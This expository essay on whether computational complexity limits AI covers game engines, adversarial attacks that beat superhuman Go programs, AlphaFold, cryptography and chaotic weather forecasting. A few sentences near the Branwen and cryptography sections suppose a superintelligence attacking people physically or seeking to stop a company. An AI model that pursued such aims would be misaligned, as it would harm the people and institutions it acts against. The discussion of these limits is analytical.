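| Shogi (Japanese chess) | about 10^71 | Unknown |
| Go | about 2 × 10^170 | Unknown |

The chess and shogi figures come from *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs. Other estimates for chess range from 10^40 to 10^50.

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess on an n × n board takes exponential time in the worst case, if there is no rule that ends long games as draws. J. M. Robson soon proved the same for Go under Japanese rules. Unlike the results about NP-hard problems, these proofs do not depend on the unproved assumption that P ≠ NP. But they show how the difficulty grows with the size of the board, not how hard the ordinary board is. For example, Robson also proved that checkers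 on an n × n board takes exponential time, yet researchers have solved it on the usual 8 × 8 board.

Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, announced that result after 18 years of work. They calculated the correct result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, then searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached those positions. The forward search examined about 10^14 positions, or one in every five million possible positions. The team had spent seven years calculating the positions with up to eight pieces before pausing the project in 1996. In 2001, faster hardware let them repeat that calculation in a month.

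The solution to checkers, a far smaller game than chess, is a strategy that guarantees at least a draw. Schaeffer's program Chinook was already much stronger than every human player in 1996, 11 years before researchers found this strategy.

If solving chess also required searching one position in five million, the search would cover about 2 × 10^40 positions. A machine that examined 500 million positions a second would need around 10^24 years. This estimate is crude because nobody knows what share of the positions a proof would need.

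### How AlphaZero avoids the full search

Early chess programs looked a limited number of moves ahead, then used a formula written by human experts to estimate who was winning. The formula counted the pieces and added or subtracted points for factors such as king safety. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second this way. Nobody found a formula that worked well for Go.

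AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learns for itself how to evaluate positions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game but no human games or advice. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), which estimates how the game will end.

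The program then plans with Monte Carlo tree search, as MC-AIXI-CTW did. In each simulation, it follows the moves with the highest scores until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. In the usual version of this method, the score is roughly:

score = average value so far + probability × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose the program has run 100 simulations from a position with three legal moves:

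| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| B | 30% | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 10% | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B because it looks almost as good as A and the program has examined it less. When the simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, so the program doesn't have to follow the game to its end. The program includes that estimate in the average for every move that led to the position. After the last simulation, it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

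AlphaZero trains by playing both sides of a game in this way. Each position in the finished game then provides two lessons. The result, z, shows how wrong the network's value, v, was. The share of visits each move received, π, provides a better guide to good moves than the network's first guess, p, because it comes after a search. Training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

(z − v)^2 − π · log p + a small penalty for large weights

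If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player then lost, the first term is (−1 − 0.2)^2 = 1.44. The second term is smallest when p matches π. The improved network makes the next search better, and that search produces better training targets. The value the network learns is an estimate of how the game would end if AlphaZero played both sides, which may differ from the result of perfect play.

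In chess, AlphaZero overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading free program, after four hours of training on more than 5,000 of Google's specialized chips. AlphaZero then won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected to the match, partly because Stockfish had to spend exactly a minute on each move and ran on different hardware. A 1,000-game match that DeepMind published a year later was closer, with 155 wins for AlphaZero, 6 losses and 839 draws.

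Stockfish's developers later combined a small neural network with alpha-beta search. The first version to do this gained about 130 rating points in 2020 and still ran on ordinary laptops, according to *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of how better engines affected human chess.

The developers also made the search more selective. In a test on the project's *Useful data* page, Stockfish 17 examined 6.3 million positions to search from the starting position to a nominal depth of 30 moves. With 35 choices at every move, a full search to that depth would examine about 10^46 positions, and even a perfect alpha-beta search would examine about 10^23. Stockfish skips nearly all of these positions using rules of thumb that are usually, but not always, right.

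### Superhuman and still beatable

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which predict scores from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. A 200-point lead should give 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

The best chess program in mid-2021 had a rating of 3547, 665 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. Taken literally, that gap implies that Carlsen would score about 2% of the points against it. The exact figure is doubtful because engines get their ratings mainly by playing other engines, and the Stockfish project warns that ratings from different groups of opponents are difficult to compare. A safer conclusion is that no human is a serious opponent for a leading program.

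Leading programs are not perfect either. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 points over version 18 in its developers' tests and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. If version 18 had played perfectly, no later version could have beaten it except from openings that were already lost.

Strong play does not even require search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) describes a DeepMind network that picks its move from the current position alone. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on the website Lichess, where ratings differ from those in official tournaments.

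These results count against one argument that computational complexity protects people's jobs. The technologist Nathan Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems will always be too complex for computers, so people who can make progress on them need not worry about running out of work. In the same passage he mentioned that AI programs had already mastered chess and Go. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that chess and Go are hard in exactly this sense, and computers beat people at them anyway. Branwen also quotes Aaronson making a similar point, that robots trying to defeat humanity would need only imperfect methods that are better than ours.

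### What more computing buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected the ratings of chess and Go programs and the computing power each one used. The chess data covered 31 programs from 1957 to 2019. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. Each further gain of that size required another tenfold increase, so steady progress took exponentially more computing power.

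This looks much less discouraging as a ratio of scores than in Elo points, which are logarithmic, like decibels. A player with a 242-point lead should score about four points for every one the opponent scores, so ten times as much computing multiplies the ratio of their scores by about four.

The average for chess also hides large differences. Giving a program longer to think has the same effect as using a faster processor, so testers can measure the value of hardware this way.

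| Programs | Extra computing or time | Points gained | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 10 times | 242 | 73 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 10 times | 246 | 74 |
| Older Stockfish, 10 seconds per player | 8 times | about 393 | 131 |
| Older Stockfish, 60 seconds per player | 8 times | 218 | 73 |
| Stockfish 14, 60 seconds per player | 8 times | about 64 | 21 |

The first two rows come from Thompson and colleagues. The others come from *Useful data*, where players also got a small amount of extra time with each move. For the last row, testers played Stockfish 14 against Stockfish 17. Giving the older program eight times as long reduced its deficit from 72 points to 7.

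Extra time helps a program less when it already has plenty, but this is partly because of draws. Good players draw most games from a balanced position, so a better move often doesn't change the result. When the testers started from deliberately unbalanced openings, the same eightfold increase in time added about 118 points instead of 64. Chess also has a ceiling, because nobody can do better than perfect play. The diminishing returns in the table might therefore be a poor guide to tasks with much more room for improvement.

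### Old programs on new machines

Thompson and colleagues found that differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go. But newer programs usually had better methods as well as faster machines, so these figures attribute some of the gains from better methods to hardware. Thompson and colleagues partly intend this, since they count methods that programmers developed to make use of faster machines as part of the effect of computing. They base their claim that computing causes the improvement on engineers' experiments rather than on the statistics alone.

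Moving programs between machines better separates the effects of hardware and software. In 2021 a contributor to the forum LessWrong repeatedly halved the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a 2016 program, could examine per move. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that the first halving, from 17.5 million positions, lowered its rating by only 14 points, while the last, from about 8,500 to 4,300, lowered it by 335. Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level with roughly 100,000 positions per move, a number Deep Blue examined in about half a millisecond.

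With the right program, an ordinary home computer from the mid-1990s could therefore have played as well as Kasparov. The exact year is uncertain. The contributor's first estimate, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), was 1994 and the second was 1997, although the speeds listed in the second post suggest that a 1995 machine would have been enough.

The contributor also ran the test in the other direction. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. A good home processor became only about eight times faster in those eight years. That speed-up raised the old program's rating by 189 points, or 30% to 50% of the gap between the two programs, depending on the rating list used. Better methods explain the rest. The contributor tested only very fast games, so the shares might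 differ in slower ones.

More recent data also show large gains from algorithmic progress. The Computer Chess Index (2026) tests every version of Stockfish on the same processor:

| Version | Released | Rating in fast games | Rating in the slowest games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3309 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3530 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3665 |
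| Gain from 8 to 18 | | 521 | 356 |

None of that gain comes from a faster processor during play. The Stockfish project estimates that version 14 needs about 6 times as long as version 17 to play equally well in fast games, and 16 times as long in slower ones. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, also gained over 100 points when a better neural network design of about the same size replaced its old one.

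Better methods also take a lot of hardware to develop. Chessformer reports that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test over 10,000 possible improvements a year. Stockfish's latest network learned from hundreds of billions of positions that Leela had evaluated. A programmer in 1995 had a machine that could have run a Kasparov-level program, but lacked the computers that later developers used to find and tune one.

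### Losing to strange moves

The best Go programs have a weakness that ordinary matches did not reveal. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, a free Go program that is far stronger than any human. These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although they were not good at Go, by creating unusual positions in which it made serious mistakes. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs that they had not been trained against.

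Wang and colleagues found that human experts could also learn the attack and use it to win consistently without help from a computer. In 2023 one of the researchers, a strong amateur, beat a top program in 14 of 15 games.

AlphaZero-type programs learn mostly from positions in games against themselves. If they never play a strange strategy, they get little practice answering it, and their evaluations of the resulting positions can be badly wrong. A search that relies on those evaluations may overlook the danger. The checkers strategy does not have this weakness, because Schaeffer and colleagues proved that it cannot lose to any opponent.

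KataGo's developers and other researchers have tried to fix the problem by training programs against the attack. This helped against known attacks, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying weakness remained. In 2024 an overlapping team tested several defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different network design. Newly trained attackers still beat every version, mostly with variations on the original trick. A program's rating measures how well it does against its usual opponents, so someone who can practise against a copy of a highly rated program may still find a weakness that the rating doesn't reflect.

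### Tasks without free practice

AlphaZero's method depends on exact rules, a full view of the position, a clear result at the end and practice games that require only computing time. Its training used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions in total. A person studying one position a minute without sleeping would need about 5,500 years. Silver and colleagues used the same training method for each game but trained a separate network, so the chess network could not play Go.

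Some of these conditions are easier to relax than others. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, so a player's best move depends on what the opponents might hold and what they think the player holds. A good player also has to bluff unpredictably. This requires a different kind of search, but in 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker after learning by playing against itself. The same year, DeepMind's MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess without access to the rules when planning. It had learned from experience to predict the consequences of each move.

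Both programs still had many quick practice games to learn from. Someone developing a drug or negotiating a treaty gets few attempts, and each may take months or years. A simulator can provide more practice, but it helps only as far as it resembles the real task, and a program trained in it may learn to exploit its errors. Faster hardware would allow more simulated attempts without making the simulator more accurate. Language models get much of their knowledge from human writing instead, and how much they gain from more computing is a separate question.

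Perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, so even an ideal player cannot force a win against someone who avoids every losing move. Real contests also rarely begin with equal forces. A reader of the old-engine experiment suggested testing how many missing pieces a stronger program could make up for in chess, and how large a handicap it could overcome in Go. The answer would depend on the opponent as well as the program's skill, because a program that starts without its queen can still win if its opponent makes enough mistakes.

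## Protein folding, a hard problem made practical by data

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 standard kinds, that folds into a particular shape in water. The shape largely determines what the protein does, such as which other molecules it can attach to. Laboratories can read a chain's sequence cheaply, but measuring its shape takes months or years, so biologists have wanted since the 1960s to calculate the shape from the sequence. Only an experiment shows the true shape, so a folding program can't check its own answers, unlike a chess program, which can determine who won each practice game.

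### More shapes than a protein could try

In *How to Fold Graciously*, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal (1969) considered a protein of 150 amino acids, whose backbone can rotate at 300 places. If each place allows ten angles, the protein has 10^300 possible shapes. Yet proteins fold in a few seconds, enough time by his estimate to try at most about 10^8 shapes.

More cautious assumptions lead to the same puzzle. In *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times*, Ivankov and Finkelstein (2020) assume only two possible positions for each of 100 amino acids. If the chain tried a new shape every picosecond (a trillionth of a second), it would take about 40 billion years to try all 2^100 shapes, roughly three times the age of the universe.

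Levinthal concluded that proteins do not search at random. He thought that neighbouring stretches of the chain quickly form stable pieces, which guide the rest. Similarly, a combination lock with 100 dials of ten digits each has 10^100 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 900 turns. In *Levinthal's paradox*, Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992) showed with a simple model that an energy penalty of only a few times the thermal energy for each wrong local position reduces the search from an astronomical time to a biologically realistic one.

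Ivankov and Finkelstein think that this leaves something out, because proteins also fold in conditions where the folded and unfolded forms are equally stable. In their account, folding starts in one part of the chain and spreads, as ice spreads through water. The time depends on an energy barrier:

time ≈ 10 nanoseconds × e^(barrier)

with the barrier measured in units of thermal energy. If the whole chain had to find its shape at once, the barrier would grow with the number of amino acids, L. For L = 100, a barrier of 100 gives about 10^28 years. When folding spreads, the energy cost comes from the boundary between the folded and unfolded parts, which grows only as L^(2/3). That gives a barrier of about 21.5 and a time of about 20 seconds. The exact barrier varies from protein to protein, and the time still grows quickly with length. They put the practical limit at about 500 amino acids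 for a chain that folds as one unit.

Levinthal's count shows only that trying every shape is hopeless. The proofs of NP-hardness cover every possible method, but they apply to simplified models. In the most popular model, a protein is a string of beads on a grid, and some of the beads avoid water. A shape scores one point for each pair of water-avoiding beads that are next to each other on the grid but not on the string, and the best shape has the highest score. For example, a string of four beads with water-avoiding beads at both ends scores 0 when straight and 1 when bent into a square. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues (1998), in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding*, proved that finding the best shape is NP-hard even on a flat grid. They did this by showing how to turn a problem already known to be hard, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, into a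 string of beads to fold.

An approximate answer is easier to get in this model but not very useful. Hart's *Fast Protein Folding in the Hydrophobic-hydrophilic Model Within Three-eights of Optimal* describes fast methods that guarantee at least three-eighths of the best possible score. If the best shape has 80 contacts, the methods guarantee only 30, and a string with 30 contacts may look nothing like the best one. A biologist needs the right shape, which a guaranteed score does not provide.

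### Naam's argument from chemistry

The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, used this kind of difficulty to argue that more intelligence would gain less than people expect. He writes that a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power than it did when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet protein folding and the behaviour of drugs in the body are still hard to calculate. An exact calculation requires solving the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which is infeasible for more than a few electrons. Even the fastest and least accurate approximations take time that grows with the square of the system's size. Naam applies the same reasoning to an AI that designs its successor, and expects its gains to shrink with each round.

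His evidence mixes two very different growth rates. With a trillion times more computing power, a method whose running time grows as N^2 can handle a system a million times larger, but one whose running time grows as 2^N can handle only about 40 more particles. Simulating a folding protein with approximate physics is closer to N^2, but the baseline amount of computation is enormous. The simulation usually advances a femtosecond or two per step, so following a protein for one second takes around 10^15 steps. The approximations also have to be very accurate, since a folded protein is only slightly more stable than an unfolded one.

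Naam also assumed that a program would have to work out the shape from the physics. According to *Starting at Go*, a 2023 article on the history of the field, researchers had begun by around 2010 to use statistics from evolution instead.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

Suppose the 20th amino acid in a protein has a positive charge and touches the 85th, which has a negative one. If a mutation makes the 20th negative, the two repel, and the protein may work properly again only if the 85th becomes positive. Someone who compared this protein across hundreds of species would see the two positions change together and could guess that they touch, even though 64 amino acids lie between them on the chain.

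AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, uses this kind of evidence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the program searches databases for sequences related to that of the protein whose shape it is predicting. One of these databases covers 2.2 billion sequences in 66 million families. The program also looks for similar proteins whose shapes are already known, though it can work without them.

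The network then fills in two tables. One lists the related sequences, and the other has an entry for every pair of amino acids that represents how they lie in relation to each other. Information passes back and forth between the tables through 48 layers. To update the entry for a pair, the network looks at triangles. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can be at most 10 ångströms apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)

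The last stage turns the tables into coordinates. Every amino acid starts at the same point as a separate rigid piece, and the network repeatedly shifts and turns the pieces. It can break the chain, which lets it adjust all parts at once. The program then feeds its answer back into the network for further passes. It found the final shape of one easy protein within the first few layers, but rearranged the pieces of a difficult one from the COVID-19 virus until nearly the end.

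AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in laboratories. The archive held about 170,000 structures in 2020, with many proteins appearing more than once, and the network trained on those released by the end of April 2018. That is a small number for a neural network. Jumper and colleagues credit its inductive bias, the assumptions about geometry and physics in its design, for its ability to learn so much from them. The network learned other regularities itself. For example, it forms hydrogen bonds correctly, though nobody gave it a formula that rewards them.

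The researchers created more training data by having a trained network predict shapes for about 350,000 sequences with no measured structure. They kept the predictions that the network rated reliable and trained a new network on a mixture of these and the measured structures, which improved accuracy considerably. Training a network took about 11 days on 128 processor cores specialized for machine learning.

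### The blind test

CASP is a competition held every two years in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a commentary from 2021, explains that teams typically get three weeks, and that the organizers choose proteins that are harder than average. AlphaFold 2 entered the 14th round in 2020. This table shows the median error in the positions of atoms:

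| Test | AlphaFold 2 | Next best method |
|---|---|---|
| CASP14, backbone | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |
| CASP14, all atoms | 1.5 ångströms | 3.5 ångströms |
| 3,144 newer structures, backbone | 1.46 ångströms | – |

A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so the typical backbone error in the competition was less than the width of an atom. These figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* gives a backbone error of about 1.5 ångströms over 96 targets, which is still very accurate. The last row is reassuring because nobody selected those proteins for a contest, and the researchers excluded any with a close match in the training data.

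The program also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is, and these estimates agree fairly well with the measured errors. The sampling methods for medical diagnosis gave no indication of how accurate their results were.

Speed was no longer the obstacle either. With one graphics processor, the network takes about 0.6 minutes for a chain of 256 amino acids, 1.1 minutes for 384 and 2.1 hours for 2,500. The longest chain has about 10 times as many amino acids as the shortest and takes about 200 times as much time, so the time grows somewhat faster than the square of the length. Naam thought this growth rate discouraging, but a biologist can easily wait two hours for an answer that used to take a year.

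The supply of related sequences matters more. Accuracy drops sharply when the program finds fewer than about 30, while finding more than 100 helps little. Jumper and colleagues tested this by removing two large databases, which consist mostly of sequences from microbes in soil, seawater and other environments. Removing either one lowered accuracy by less than a point on average on a 100-point scale, but removing both lowered it by 6.1 points. A few proteins lost more than 20 points, and a faster processor would not have made up for their missing sequences.

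### What AlphaFold 2 leaves out

Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) announced AlphaFold 2 as "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology". The program met the challenge of predicting a protein's final shape. It does not show how the protein reaches that shape or prove that a better one is impossible. Jumper and colleagues say it produces the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. This is usually a single snapshot, although many proteins work by changing shape. They also found that it performs much worse on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein.

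It does not solve the NP-hard problem either. *The Role of Chemistry Across Disciplines From Humanities to Life Sciences* (2026) raises the possibility that successes like this hint at a fast method for all NP problems, but considers it more likely that real folding is not one of the hard cases. The second explanation is much better, because evolution keeps only proteins that fold reliably within the life of a cell, and a chain that encoded a hard case would probably never find its best shape. Levinthal already doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would have a unique shape.

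Yudkowsky has argued that AI's success at folding was predictable for roughly this reason. *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that evolution's success doesn't show that folding is easy in general. Over billions of years, natural selection picked out a small, repetitive set of sequences that fold well, and AlphaFold learned the patterns in that set. The essay goes too far in claiming that any such program is guaranteed to fail outside the set. AlphaFold 2 often predicts the shapes of proteins designed by scientists, which have no evolutionary relatives. But those sequences were chosen to fold stably, so they don't test the hard cases either.

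Newer systems cover some of what was missing. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs introduced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In 2025 researchers at MIT released Boltz-2, which also estimates how tightly a small molecule will bind. The same year, Microsoft researchers published BioEmu, which generates a range of shapes that a protein moves between. BioEmu learned partly from long physics simulations and partly from laboratory measurements of stability, so the physical approach is in use again, now as a source of training data.

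Structure prediction can shorten the start of drug development. In 2023 a team that included Insilico Medicine used AlphaFold's predicted structure of CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer. No measured structure of the protein was available. Within 30 days of choosing this target, the team had found a molecule that bound to it, after making only seven. The molecule bound weakly, but a second round produced one that bound more strongly. Researchers still have to learn whether such a molecule is safe, whether it reaches the right tissue and whether blocking the protein helps patients.

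Even when AI designs a drug, testing it in people takes years. The best-known trial of such a drug is of rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. It picked a candidate in about 18 months, but the first two phases of human trials took about three years. The second phase had 71 patients and reported its results in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more on average, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 patients, so the result is promising but uncertain. The trial also gives little evidence of how much structure prediction contributed, because it tested the product of the whole AI design process.

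### Branwen's reply, premise by premise

Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses Naam's posts as its main example and sets out the argument behind them as a chain of premises. Most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse. Agents can solve such tasks only at small sizes, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. Solving slightly larger ones brings slightly greater rewards, which have small long-term effects. Even many AIs together would therefore change little. Branwen thinks the conclusion follows, but that the premises are doubtful or false.

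The claim that most important tasks are hard relies on proofs about methods that are exact, work on every input and use no randomness. An agent can give up some of these requirements. It can use a randomized method and run it several times to make an error unlikely. It can specialize, as programs do when they sort whole numbers faster than any general-purpose sorting method could. Or it can accept a nearly optimal answer.

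Branwen's main example is the travelling-salesman problem, the NP-hard problem of finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Researchers have found the shortest tour for a list of 85,900 cities, even though the number of possible tours has more than 380,000 digits. By 2007 they also had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

These results depend on the distances coming from a map. If the distance between two cities could be any number, no fast method could guarantee a tour even within 100 times the length of the shortest, unless P = NP. In some diagnostic networks, too, finding an approximate answer with a guarantee is as intractable as finding the exact one. So an agent can often avoid the worst case, but someone has to find a structure in the problem that makes this possible.

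An agent can also change the problem. A warehouse owner who can't build a robot that sees as well as a person can paint lines on the floor for the robot to follow. AlphaFold 2's designers similarly replaced a question about energy with one about patterns in measured protein shapes. Protein folding, which Naam used as an example, therefore turned out to support Branwen's argument.

The next premise is that the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others. Branwen replies that complexity theory deliberately ignores constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth rate while one is thousands of times faster because it has better code, specialized chips or more machines. This reply is good when running time grows as N^2 but weak when only an exponential method works, because extra speed then barely increases the size of the problems an agent can solve.

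Even a slight lead can bring large rewards in a competition. Branwen uses chess ratings to estimate that a 2016 program would win about 94% of games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If there were no draws, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can also accumulate. An investor who earns 1% a year more than a rival has about 64% more money after 50 years. An AI can also be copied, whereas a champion Go player takes about 15 years to train.

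Branwen concludes that complexity theory shows only that neither people nor AIs are all-powerful. That is a fair verdict on the general argument, but it doesn't show that any particular task is feasible. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post from the same debate, goes further and claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do, but cryptography is a good reason to doubt that.

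### Problems made to be hard

An encryption system with 256-bit keys scrambles a message using a random string of 256 binary digits. In a good system, a key with one wrong digit produces gibberish, just as a key with half its digits wrong does, so an attacker can't improve a guess step by step or settle for an approximate answer. Because the keys are random, they have no pattern for a specialized method to exploit, and knowing a million other people's keys reveals nothing about the next one.

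Trying every key is also hopeless. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the limits of physics, would need about 500 million times the age of the universe to test all 2^256 keys.

NP-hardness alone would not make a code secure, because a code has to be hard to break for nearly every key its users might generate. Nobody has proved that any practical code has this property, and a proof that P ≠ NP would not be enough to show it. A new method could still break a trusted code. For instance, a large enough quantum computer would break the codes that rely on factoring, so engineers are replacing them. But the better codes have survived decades of attacks by people with strong reasons to break them.

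AI has not changed this so far. The Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes a world in which AI and other advances deliver most of the benefits people hoped to get from a fast method for NP problems, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. Real tasks such as protein folding and route planning have structure that a program can learn, whereas cryptographers try to remove any such structure from their codes.

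Attackers usually obtain secret information without breaking the code that protects it, for example by stealing the key. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency has done this, such as intercepting computers in the post to alter them, tapping the cables between data centres, and finding bugs in widely used software before anyone else. In the discussion under *10 quick takes about AGI*, the author accepts that even a superintelligence may be unable to break some codes, but doubts that this would protect anyone from an AI that could attack them physically.

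That depends on whether there is another way to reach the goal. Suppose the only copy of a document is on an encrypted disk, and its owner destroyed the key before dying. A superintelligence that wanted the document would have to break the encryption, because there is nobody to trick into revealing the key and no copy of it to steal. If it wanted to stop the owner's company from operating, it would have many other options.

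### Fifty years of measurements

By Levinthal's time, experiments had shown that many unfolded proteins return to their original shape by themselves in a test tube. The sequence and the laws of physics are therefore enough to determine the shape of such a protein. Physicists had known the relevant laws since the 1920s, but they could not carry out the necessary computation. An ideal Bayesian agent that knew those laws could have calculated the shapes in 1969, before anyone had measured them.

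Researchers got around the limit by measuring proteins' shapes, so they could find where the atoms end up without calculating how they got there. By 2021 they had measured about 100,000 different proteins. At six months each, that is 50,000 years of work, whereas training the network took 11 days. Governments and laboratories had paid for the measurements long before anyone knew how to train such a network, and had made the results public.

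Better methods also made a large difference. Rival teams at CASP14 could use the same public archive, and several used the same database of sequences, but the best of them had a median error almost three times that of AlphaFold 2. A more intelligent designer might have reached AlphaFold's accuracy earlier, or with fewer structures, though nobody knows how many fewer. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures, and a network like AlphaFold 2 could have learned very little from them. A superintelligence at that time would have had to run many experiments of its own or find a practical way to calculate shapes from physics, which researchers still don't have.

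Archives still cover only some of what a drug developer needs to know. When *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* appeared in 2021, only 35% of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, and many of those entries covered just a fragment of the protein. AlphaFold could fill many of the gaps because proteins resemble one another. No comparable archive exists for the effects of new molecules in the human body, and building one would require giving the molecules to people and observing the results.

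## Weather forecasting, where measurement sets the limit

Weather forecasters have the kind of archive that drug developers lack. It covers the whole atmosphere, hour by hour, for decades, and programs trained on it now rival the best physical simulations. But forecasters never know the exact state of the atmosphere when a forecast begins. Small errors in their estimate of that state grow until they ruin the forecast, and more computing can't recover details that nobody measured.

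### Errors that double

Around 1960 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, reran part of a simple weather simulation. He typed in 0.506 instead of 0.506127 and got completely different results, as Plus Magazine's *Butterfly flap felt across world* recounts. Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, explained how this can happen even when exact rules determine every step. In many systems whose motion never repeats, two slightly different starting states can develop into very different ones, which scientists now call chaos.

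In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly exponentially:

error after t days = starting error × 2^(t / doubling time)

Lorenz's rounding changed the number by about one part in 4,000. An error of that size grows to about the size of the number itself after 12 doublings, because 2^12 is 4,096.

Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every 1.5 days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found doubling times of about 33 to 37 hours in several machine-learning weather models, close to the usual estimates for physical models. At that rate, measurements ten times as accurate would keep a forecast useful for about 5 days longer (log2(10) × 1.5 ≈ 3.3 × 1.5). Measurements a hundred times as accurate would add about 10 days, and measurements a million times as accurate would add about 30. Each additional 5 days requires another tenfold improvement in accuracy, much as steady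 gains in chess require repeatedly multiplying computing power.

### A horizon that better instruments might not move

If forecast errors always took the same time to double, a forecaster with good enough instruments could still predict as far ahead as anyone liked. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere is less predictable than this, and *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains his argument. Errors in the position and strength of a storm system 1,000 kilometres wide double about every three days. Errors in the individual clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds faster still. Because air at each scale affects air at the others, errors in the eddies spread to the clouds and then to the storm.

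Palmer imagines a physical model that divides the atmosphere into boxes 10 kilometres wide and treats the air in each box as uniform. Even with perfect observations, it forecasts storms well for only seven days. A new computer then allows boxes half as wide. If errors at the newly visible scale double twice as fast, the improvement adds only half of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

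7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) = 14 days

| Width of boxes | Forecast range | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 days | 1 |
| 5 km | 10.5 days | 8 times as much |
| 2.5 km | 12.25 days | 64 times |
| 1.25 km | 13.1 days | 512 times |
| about 10 m | 13.99 days | about a billion times |

The last column assumes that each halving requires four times as many boxes and twice as many time steps. Faster hardware would make the finer grids possible, but it would never extend the range past 14 days. Lorenz described a limit "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". An ideal Bayesian agent with unlimited computing power would therefore face this informational limit too, unless its measurements had exactly zero error.

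The 14 days in this example come from round numbers, and Palmer adds that nobody had proved that the exact equations of fluid flow behave this way. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the usual figure of two weeks instead to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, whose early model had an error-doubling time of five days. They also list more recent estimates. One group calculated in 2019 that useful forecasts outside the tropics would extend to about 15 days if starting errors were ten times smaller than today's. Simulations that start from two almost identical atmospheres put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 within them.

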